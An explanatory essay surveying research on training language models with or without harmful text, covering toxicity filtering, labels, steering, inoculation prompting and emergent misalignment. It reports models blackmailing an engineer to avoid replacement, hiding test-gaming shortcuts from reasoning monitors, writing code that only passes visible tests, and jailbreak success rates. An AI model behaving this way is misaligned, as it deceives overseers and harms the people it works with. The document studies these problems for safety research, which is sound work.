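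A model may stay ignorant of technical knowledge for longer than it stays ignorant of a harmful moral perspective. EleutherAI releases open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Its paper *Deep Ignorance* argues that developers should begin by removing concerning data from pretraining, because users can easily undo later safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Instructions for making a weapon can depend on many specific details that appear in few documents, so a filter has a reasonable chance of removing enough of those details. Filtering may work less well for racial supremacism, which is a much simpler idea and is widely described.

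EleutherAI's point about fine-tuning weakens the argument for teaching a model about racism and then correcting it, at least for open-weight models. A company that runs its own assistant can keep the correction in place, but a user who wants help writing an exclusionary housing policy may be able to fine-tune an open-weight model to remove the correction and keep the knowledge.

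## Evidence that exposure and labels make correction easier

Developers who find a segregationist pamphlet in their training text can treat it in four ways.

| Treatment | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Delete it | Nothing from the pamphlet |
| Keep it unmarked | The pamphlet, looking like any other document |
| Keep it with a label | The pamphlet, with a marker for harmful text in front |
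| Keep descriptions, drop advocacy | A historian's account of the pamphlet, but not the pamphlet |

Only labelled text resembles a lending data set with a column for race. That column lets a developer look up an applicant's group, and then fit separate cut-offs or compare approval rates. Unlabelled text is more like a data set that has postcodes but no column for race. A model may learn to tell racist documents from others, but its training rewards it for continuing a racist pamphlet just as it does for continuing an encyclopaedia. Training on unfiltered, unlabelled text therefore exposes a model to harmful perspectives without yet amounting to awareness.

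The fourth treatment depends on distinguishing description from advocacy. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page discusses something harmful, like an encyclopaedia article on the history of American riots, while a toxic page promotes it. In large web collections, 2.1 to 4.1% of the content was toxic and 3.4 to 10.6% was topical. The paper recommends removing the toxic pages and keeping the topical ones. Keyword filters often confuse the two because topical pages can contain the same words as toxic ones, such as "self-harm" in an article on preventing suicide.

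Some harmful text neither discusses racism nor openly promotes it. The housing association's draft policy, which contains the phrase "settled character of the estate", does neither, so a classifier would probably label it safe.

### Filtering and recognising toxic text

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports that filtering out toxic text makes a model less toxic but worse at identifying toxicity. Shayne Longpre and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on text selected in different ways. To filter for toxicity, they used Perspective, a tool that scores text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity, and removed every document that scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold removed 39% of one collection.

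They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and tested whether it could identify more. This comes close to testing whether developers could filter the pretraining text and supply bad examples later. The models with the most heavily filtered pretraining text still did worst. The best results on every test came from the opposite kind of filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

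Filtering also leaves less text to learn from, which could explain part of the result, but another experiment suggests it isn't the whole explanation. Removing books, which made up 7% of a second collection and were unusually toxic, lowered the identification score by 1.3%. Removing academic papers, which made up a larger share (13%), had no effect on average.

These differences are small. On one test of offensive language, the model trained without books scored 89.9, compared with 90.7 for the model trained on everything. Fine-tuning on examples evidently taught both models most of what they needed.

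### Training on 4chan

Longpre and colleagues measured how much toxic text their models produced before anyone tried to correct them. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard also measured it after trying to correct them. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ran from 0 to 25% in steps of five points. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, a worse result couldn't come from having less of it.

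Models trained on more 4chan text were better at identifying toxic statements. To see whether their internal representations had changed too, the researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They trained one on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. On average, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained without any. The 25% model also had more heads with very accurate probes, which matters because steering works best on those heads.

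Li and colleagues explain the improvement by "entanglement". A model represents concepts as directions in a space that has fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so some directions have to overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other direction:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j ≠ i.

This is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to every other one, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another.

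Steering a model away from toxicity means shifting its activations against the toxicity direction. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the direction for medical language, reducing toxicity by 10 units also shifts medical language by 8. With an overlap of 0.3, the same reduction shifts medical language by only 3, so a developer can steer harder before the side effects become serious.

The researchers tested this idea on a tiny model that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Even the best arrangement of 12 directions in that space has a largest overlap of at least

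√((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43,

and in practice the average entanglement was about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and became less so as the researchers added examples. Toxicity is rare in filtered web text, so it may be badly entangled there. This is a plausible account of what happened in Olmo, but the probes are only indirect evidence for it.

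For the main test, they steered at three strengths, using the 30 heads with the most accurate probes. The 3,000 prompts came from Toxigen, a collection of harmless and hateful statements about 13 groups, including ethnic minorities and disabled people. Perspective scored the continuations from 0 to 100. The table also gives each model's loss on ordinary web text, which is the same average of −log P that pretraining reduces, so a lower loss means better language modelling.

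| Correction | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without any correction, adding 4chan text made the model more toxic than the clean model, just as giving a lending model the protected attribute without correcting for it often widened the gap between groups. But weak steering cut the 4chan model's toxicity by two thirds and the clean model's by only an eighth, at almost the same loss.

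Stronger steering did more damage to the model's language. A loss of 2.60 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 1 in 13, and a loss of 3.23 means about 1 in 25. The model with the toxicity score of 2.6 had therefore become much worse at predicting text.

Comparing models with similar losses is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model scored 8.2 at a loss of 2.85, while the clean model with strong steering scored 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On a second set of prompts, unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic text, the 4chan model scored 14.3 and the clean model 13.3, so the 4chan model no longer had an advantage. With weak steering, it still did better than the clean model on that set, at 20.1 compared with 24.8.

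Preference training also worked better on models trained on 4chan text. This method uses pairs of replies to train a model to make the preferred reply more probable. Afterwards, the clean model scored 38.9 on Toxigen and the model with 10% 4chan text scored 27.5. On the second set, they scored 29.7 and 13.0, and the two models' losses were nearly the same. After fine-tuning on example replies instead, the difference was much smaller, with Toxigen scores of 39.3 and 37.6.

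Adding more toxic text eventually stopped helping. With steering, toxicity fell until 4chan text made up 10% of the training data and then rose again, though it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, the Toxigen score was lowest at 15% and had risen to 29.3 by 20%. Li and colleagues think developers would have to find the right share by experiment.

An automated attack that searches for wording to make a model comply with harmful requests succeeded on 46% of 200 prompts against the strongly steered clean model and 38.5% against the strongly steered 4chan model. This difference of 15 prompts is weak evidence that the 4chan text made the model harder to attack.

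Olmo-1B is tiny by 2026 standards. Its versions scored between 31% and 33% on a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. A larger model has more dimensions in which to keep a rare concept separate. If entanglement is the right explanation, such a model might need less toxic text to represent the concept well, and the benefit of adding that text could shrink as models grow.

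### Toxic wording and moral perspectives

Measures of toxicity only partly capture harmful moral perspectives. A model steered away from toxicity could stop using slurs but still advise a housing association to make applicants document where their grandparents lived.

Toxigen comes closer to testing for an outlook, because it includes hateful statements that contain no offensive words. But Li and colleagues used Perspective to score the models' continuations, so a politely worded defence of exclusion could still have passed. They left open whether their result extends beyond toxicity. Researchers could test the argument about perspectives more directly by adding supremacist essays instead of abusive posts and measuring whether the corrected model approves of exclusionary policies.

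### Labels in the training text

A model trained on unlabeled 4chan posts gets no direct signal about which text is toxic. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) added that signal to the training data. They split a large text collection into 2,000-token passages and scored each for toxicity with Perspective, whose scores are biased against some groups. About 4% of passages scored above 0.5. The researchers put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of these, and a matching non-toxic label before 90% of the passages that scored below 0.1. They then began every prompt to the trained model with the non-toxic label.

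The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers measured the probability that at least one was toxic. Labels reduced this probability by 61% compared with ordinary training. Replacing the toxic passages with harmless ones reduced it by only 17%. In a larger model, with 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were about 70% and 20%.

Nearly all the benefit came from using the label in the prompt. When the prompt left out the label, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, which made it smaller than the reduction from filtering. Similarly, in the coaching example, knowing which applicants had been coached corrected nothing until the university subtracted the points.

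An ordinary model's prediction blends what would come next in toxic text and in non-toxic text, just as an assistant's answer can blend several perspectives. Labels let the model learn the two kinds of continuation separately, so the developer can ask for only the non-toxic kind. The model still learns about language and the world from the toxic passages. But anyone who controls the prompt can also ask for toxic continuations, as Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledged.

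Their results also complicate the claim that filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. The filtered model was 2.5% better than the ordinary one at detecting offensive and insulting text, and the labelled model was 1.3% better. They suggest that toxic sentences were less predictable for a model that had trained on very few of them, which may have made them easier to detect. When they deleted whole toxic documents without replacing them, detection became 8% worse. So a light filter may not harm recognition if developers replace what it removes.

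Li and colleagues got mixed results when they tried these labels on Olmo-1B. On Toxigen, a model with sentence labels scored 19.0, close to the weakly steered 4chan model's 16.3. On the second set of prompts it scored 30.1, barely below the clean model's 31.2. Their comparison didn't include a model trained on labelled 4chan text, which would have been the closest equivalent to a lending model with the attribute column.

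Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled much smaller pieces of text. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line, and they put a special token for "good" or "bad" in front of it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), adds that they blocked the model from producing either token when they tested it for toxicity and for leaking personal information.

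"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared five ways to pretrain models using ratings of how well text fits human preferences. Labelling the text according to its ratings gave the best balance between following those preferences and keeping the model capable. Using the ratings from the start also satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, which the paper describes as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it. The models were very small, with around 100 million parameters.

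Correction can also rely on a tool outside the model. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) make small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and keep those that lead to a lower toxicity score from such a tool. This reduced toxicity in several models without further training, and in most settings it gave the best balance between low toxicity and good text. The method needs no toxicity labels in the training text. But they tested it on existing models trained on ordinary web text, so their results don't show how well it would work on a model that had never seen toxic text.

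### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared several of these treatments in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite mildly and moderately harmful passages to add context. One original web page showed a souvenir postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynching was and its connection to racism.

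They turned the most harmful passages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and then into articles with a moral lesson. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded as each kind of text was added.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| All the original text, unmarked | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
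| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

The researchers took these measurements after safety training and then further training on school mathematics problems. Immediately after the safety training, nearly all harmful requests failed, regardless of the pretraining text. The mathematics problems were harmless, but training on them undid much of the ordinary model's protection. The results therefore show how well the correction lasts as well as whether it works at first.

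The most direct test of exposure compares the model trained on the original text with the one trained on the safest text, and they differ by only five percentage points. Maini and colleagues think the model trained on safe text did worse because it hadn't learned to respond to harmful material, but its narrower range of training text may also have contributed. The later improvements combine knowledge of harmful subjects with direct practice in refusing, so we can't tell from them how much the knowledge alone helps.

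Adding labels brought the success rate down to about 8%. The researchers inserted a special token for unsafe content throughout harmful passages. When the model writes, a search procedure can discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to that token. Labels first introduced during fine-tuning were much less durable, and the success rate was about 30% after the mathematics training. This supports labelling harmful text early, though the test used requests for things like malware and fraud, and refusing those is different from noticing a prejudiced housing rule.

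### Asking for bad behaviour during training

Two research groups independently found a way to use harmful examples in fine-tuning without labelling each one. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then removes the request when the model goes into use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model picks up both habits. If every training example begins with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model still often writes in capitals but answers in English. They think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, which reduces the pressure in training to change how the model behaves in general.

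Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to toxic text in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 24,000 replies from a Reddit debating forum, chosen because they were both persuasive and toxic. For comparison, they trained the model without an added instruction and asked it to be respectful only during testing. Four of the five inoculation instructions produced less harassment than this comparison, and the replies were slightly more persuasive. "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" worked better than "Write a harassing response", and an instruction to trigger a moderation tool didn't work.

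The method also worked on code that passes the visible test without solving the problem. The researchers trained a model only on such code, paired with instructions to write it. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly after training than before.

These results are some of the best support for the argument for exposure, because an instruction can only elicit behaviour that the model has already learned. In general, the instructions that elicited more of the unwanted behaviour before training did more to prevent it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where the researchers could measure them.

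Tan and colleagues tested the role of prior knowledge by teaching a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. An inoculation instruction that relied on one of these associations worked after this training but not before it. Similarly, an instruction to answer "as a segregationist would" could help only a model that had some idea of how segregationists answer.

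The developer has to know what to inoculate against, but doesn't have to sort the examples. Wichers and colleagues found that adding the instructions to harmless data did not significantly hurt performance on the tasks they were training. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In an experiment on flattery, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made it much less effective. Inoculation also made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to.

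Other prompts may also still trigger the unwanted behaviour. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes findings that harmless prompts resembling the inoculation instruction can bring it back, even after the model has passed standard tests. An auditor who tests only ordinary requests could miss this.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to solve this problem with a label that had no earlier meaning. Experiments by Tice and colleagues had already suggested that the text used to train a model before post-training affects how safely it behaves later. Between pretraining and post-training, O'Brien's team trained a 120-billion-parameter model on invented documents about AI systems that misbehave inside a "quarantine" context and behave normally elsewhere. A new token stood for that context.

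They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, with the quarantine token in its instructions. Without the token, the finished model gave dangerous advice in 21% of tests, compared with 49% for a model given the same fine-tuning without the extra stage or the token. On a wider range of misbehaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Putting the token in the instructions without first teaching the model what it meant didn't help.

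The model was far larger than those in the toxicity experiments, but the method had serious weaknesses. Instructions similar to those used in training could bring the bad behaviour back even without the token. The results didn't replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Ordinary inoculation prompting was better at preventing dangerous advice and about as good at preventing wider misbehaviour, so the specially taught label had no advantage over it.

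### A penalty that hid shortcuts

Correction becomes harder if training removes the signs of bad behaviour without removing the behaviour. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can check it for shortcuts, such as code written only to pass a test. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to this written reasoning.

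*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run in which a penalty applied to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

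If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have seen the number fall from 89 to 80 and thought the model was improving. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

Similarly, a bank that stops recording applicants' race can't measure the gap between groups. Google's run suggests a risk for developers who want an assistant to recognise racism, though it concerned shortcuts on tasks and so isn't direct evidence about racism or any other moral perspective. If developers penalised every mention of supremacism in the assistant's reasoning, a reviewer might no longer be able to tell whether it had missed the history behind "settled character" or had recognised it and approved the policy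 anyway.

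## When exposure changes how the model behaves

A lending model can use an applicant's race as an input without taking on that trait, because the input describes the applicant and the output is a score for the applicant. A language model doesn't separate what it learns about from what it does in this way. It learns how people argue, threaten or apologise by learning to continue their text, and it writes its own answers in the same way. A document in which somebody behaves badly therefore gives the model both information about bad behaviour and an example it can learn to reproduce.

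The argument for letting a model learn harmful perspectives assumes that representing a perspective doesn't by itself make the model act on it. Researchers have mostly tested this with text about how an AI behaves, for example whether it deceives its developers to avoid shutdown. They call a model misaligned if it acts this way against its developers' intentions. Hardly any of the experiments involve racism, so applying their results to racial supremacism is an extrapolation.

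### Training on text about AI

TurnTrout suggested that a model trained on predictions of malicious AI might fulfil them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, varying only the text about AI.

One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from the same text after a filter removed most of the material about AI. The filter used a list of terms such as "HAL 9000" and "OpenAI", and a rule that caught documents pairing a word like "robot" with one like "manipulates". It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. Two more models learned from the ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total, in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots. In one model's invented documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does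 the wrong thing, while in the other's it does the right thing.

They then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation to an AI and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful for almost any goal. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The invented documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook, and no invented documents covered their situations.

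The table gives the share of misaligned choices. For the last two columns, the models had gone through the same post-training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
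| Misaligned examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Misaligned examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Aligned examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Aligned examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% | 9% |

Before post-training, the premise fails on these questions. The model answers by predicting what an AI would do, so if it was trained on text in which AI systems deceive people, it chooses deception. Predicting the perspective and acting on it are the same thing here because the text is about the role the model is playing. A segregationist's pamphlet is about other people, and a model would have to connect it to the assistant's role before it affected the assistant's advice. Racist text might therefore have a weaker effect than text about AI, but Tice and colleagues didn't test that.

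Before post-training, the model that had seen misaligned examples throughout its training was the worst of the four main models. Afterwards, surprisingly, it was better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a behaviour easier to target later, which is also how Li's team explained their 4chan results. The improvement after post-training is what we would expect if the argument for exposure were right.

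This evidence isn't solid, though. When the misaligned examples came only in a short final stage, the post-trained model was worse than the ordinary one. The timing could explain that, but so could the amount, since the late version contained only about a tenth as many tokens of misaligned examples. The researchers also did only one training run for each mixture. The model with examples throughout had begun to improve before post-training, while it was still being trained on text about misaligned AI, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

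Aligned examples had a larger benefit than filtering, and a much clearer one. Doing both lowered the post-trained rate on article questions only slightly further, from 9% to 7%. In many of the aligned documents, the AI considers a misaligned action and explains why it won't take it. Tice and colleagues point out that the filtered model had hardly ever seen an AI face such a choice. So the models that behaved best had learned a good deal about bad behaviour, always alongside a better alternative.

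Multiple-choice questions are a weak test of how a model behaves, and these questions closely resembled the invented documents. The post-training data targeted problems other than deception, mainly toxicity and dangerous requests, so the pretraining text might matter less if a developer trained directly against deception.

### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models from 2025. Researchers trained one version of the pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on as many tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three extensively on mathematics, coding and reasoning, but left out safety training so that it couldn't hide the effect of the documents.

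On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the version with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the original experiment, and all three versions did far better than the small models had.

The order didn't hold on tests less like the documents. The researchers ran seven tests in ordinary chat, including one for deception in contexts drawn from real ChatGPT conversations. The version trained on aligned documents and the version trained on misaligned ones scored about the same on five. The aligned version did better on a blackmail scenario, while the misaligned version did better on a test of sustained concern for people's well-being. Both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. In tests that required the model to carry out tasks, such as impossible coding problems that tempt it to cheat,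 the three versions' average scores didn't differ significantly.

OpenAI had no good explanation for why documents about bad AI sometimes led to better behaviour. One possibility is that reading about failures of either kind makes them more salient, so the model learns good habits faster in later training. Another is that the model learned from the documents to detect when it was being tested. If so, the scores would overstate how well it behaves elsewhere.

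This is fairly reassuring for the premise. A capable model with no safety training was trained on hundreds of millions of tokens about AI systems behaving badly, and it didn't behave measurably worse in realistic tests. The result is less encouraging for developers who hope to improve a model just by adding good examples, since the effects of those didn't carry over to realistic tests either.

### Bad advice that spreads

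Exposure does more damage when the training text shows the assistant itself behaving badly. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes argued for enslaving humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

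Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same result by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. Wrong advice about car maintenance alone was enough. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model trained on it suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice, which makes the problem harder to catch by reading the data.

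The idea that an answer can come from any of several weighted perspectives helps explain why the damage spreads. Suppose a malicious perspective has a weight of 1%, and bad car advice is 50 times as likely to come from it as from the helpful one. If training updated the weights by Bayes' rule, one example of bad advice would raise the malicious weight to 34%, and a second would raise it to 96%. Real training changes the weights in much smaller steps, but each change affects the answers to every question, including those about money or politics.

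Wang and colleagues found evidence consistent with this account using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features, many of which a person can interpret. After the bad training, several features linked to disreputable characters were more active, and the researchers called the most important one a "toxic persona". Steering an ordinary GPT-4o towards that feature made it misaligned, and steering the models that had received the bad training away from it reduced their misalignment. The phrase "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in the written reasoning of the reasoning models they trained on bad advice.

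The persona seems to come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant representation in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, using random directions as a control. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the damage from harmful fine-tuning varies from question to question, and that a model's activations on a question beforehand help predict how badly it will answer afterwards.

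If the persona was there all along, the model could represent a malicious character without acting like one until a few thousand examples changed its behavior. The experiment with the harmless facts about Hitler followed the same pattern.

### Reading about villains and answering as one

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about bad people is enough to cause misalignment, or whether the assistant has to speak as a bad person. They first fine-tuned four open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, on subtly harmful medical, legal and security advice. After this, 17% to 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

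They then looked for the features responsible. In one model, steering a single feature that responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode produced misaligned answers 62% of the time. In another, the strongest feature concerned rigid moral rules about how men and women should behave, and steering it produced misaligned answers 35% of the time. Few of the experiments come closer than this to a harmful moral perspective that people actually hold.

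Next they searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated these features. The pages included fan sites about villains, political blogs, and stories of domination and control. Some were first-person accounts of abuse. A filter that removed everything connected with these features would delete victims' testimony along with the fantasies of people who might want to hurt them.

Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the human-written pages they had found, tidied up and paired with suitable questions. At most 4.6% of the resulting answers were misaligned, and about a third of the answers in that run were incoherent. The researchers also had a language model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Training on these produced up to 10.4% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, the largest model, with fewer than 10% incoherent. Questions and answers inspired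 by random web pages produced 4.0% misaligned answers in the same model, so the subject of the pages mattered.

Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role more than it teaches the model a new one. If so, training on replies in which the assistant talks like a villain would change its behavior, but training on a page about a villain would not. That would support keeping histories of segregation in the training data.

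There are two reasons for caution. First, the models trained on human-written pages often stopped answering coherently, so the pages may have failed to make them malicious only because they were in the wrong format. Second, the documents that Tice and colleagues invented changed the models' answers considerably, even though they weren't replies from an assistant. Those documents were about AI, which may have connected them to the assistant's role, but they were also written by a language model. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing caused their own result.

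Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse if a developer notices it. Wang and colleagues used 200 harmless examples to remove it from a model trained on insecure code. Preventing it is harder. Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on aligned examples did not protect a model from later bad fine-tuning.

### Withholding knowledge of weapons

Filtering has worked better on dangerous technical knowledge. At Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained models on what was left. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed

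(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

of what the model knew beyond chance. General knowledge, prose, code and harmless chemistry and biology showed no significant loss.

That is a modest effect on a model that had little knowledge to begin with. *Deep Ignorance*, from EleutherAI, reports a stronger one. EleutherAI removed documents containing terms connected with biological threats, about 8% of the total, and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. The filtered models scored low on questions about such threats but did as well as the unfiltered model on other tasks. Adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, over 10,000 steps, didn't fully restore the knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

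Tice and colleagues took their unfiltered model from the same project, so the two experiments are easy to compare. Both used models of the same size and removed a similar share of the text by searching for key terms. Filtering left one model lastingly ignorant of the biology, but the model trained without text about AI still chose the misaligned action 31% of the time.

A filter that misses a few documents will usually still keep a model from learning a technical procedure, but it will almost never keep the model from learning an outlook such as racial supremacism. One reason is that a procedure depends on many details, while the outlook is a simple idea that many texts describe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a procedure has 12 essential details and a model has a 70% chance of learning each one after filtering. If the chances are independent, it learns all 12 with a probability of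 0.7¹², or about 1%. But if the filter leaves only 100 documents that describe the outlook, and each independently has a 5% chance of getting the idea across, the model learns it with a probability of 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

Another reason is that a model can lack a fact, but it always has some way of behaving. A model that doesn't know how to grow a pathogen gives a useless answer, which is what the developer wanted. But a model that has read nothing about AI systems and shutdown still has to do something when a user threatens to shut it down. Filtering removed some bad examples without replacing them, and the filtered model's answers to personality questions moved closer to random choice. It also scored higher than the unfiltered model on manipulative and callous traits.

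Users can also supply material that the filter removed. EleutherAI's filtered models could use dangerous biological information when it appeared in the prompt, for instance through a search tool, and none of the defences it tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with providing this information in the prompt. An attacker might need pages of technical material to restore what the filter removed about biology, but a user can describe a racist outlook in a sentence.

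Texts on the same subject can differ in whether they convey knowledge or an outlook. Chen and colleagues proposed filtering out research papers that explain how an AI could deceive its overseers, and Tice and colleagues thought it might be worth removing detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Both proposals target technical details, even though the subject is misaligned behaviour. Similarly, a developer could remove manuals for organising racist harassment and keep histories that explain why people did it.

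Developers may eventually be able to keep knowledge in a model while restricting who can use it. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Anthropic describes storing knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses in separate modules, which an operator can switch on or off. This should work better for virology than for supremacism, because nobody has shown that the knowledge relevant to supremacism can be isolated in this way.

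### Teaching the reasons

If developers can't leave a behavior unspecified, they have to teach the model how to behave. Anthropic had to work out how to do this after finding in 2025 that leading models, including Claude, sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional tests. In a typical test, the model works as an agent inside a company, learns that an engineer plans to replace it, and discovers from emails that the engineer is having an affair.

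Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that a gap in Claude's safety training was largely to blame. Almost all of that training was ordinary chat. When given tools and a dramatic situation, Claude tended to treat the prompt as the start of a story and continue it as its pretraining text would suggest. In one test, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the story had a different name, as if the safety training applied only to "Claude" and not to AI systems in general.

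Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resists temptation in similar situations lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers used new responses in which the assistant still behaved well but also discussed the ethics of what it was doing and gave its reasons.

Training on examples in which the assistant gives advice was even more efficient. In these examples, the user faces the dilemma and could get something reasonable by breaking a rule or evading oversight, and the assistant helps the user think it through. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the tests. The quality of the advice was crucial. The rate rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude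 should behave and why.

Good advice of this kind has to discuss wrongdoing. To explain why blackmail is ruled out, an assistant has to describe what it would do to the engineer. After the training, Claude's reasoning in the tests considered the affair as possible leverage and rejected that as manipulative. A model kept ignorant of blackmail couldn't have learned to reason this way, though it also might not have thought of blackmail.

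Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, before any training on conversations. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and similar improvements persisted through later reinforcement learning. Tice and colleagues had found that fiction helped little. One of their collections, which added a loyal AI companion to Huckleberry Finn and other old stories, helped far less than documents about specific high-stakes choices. The difference might be that Anthropic's stories described the character's reasons and state of mind, but its models were also much more capable.

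Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone. But in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had learned from the broader material. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

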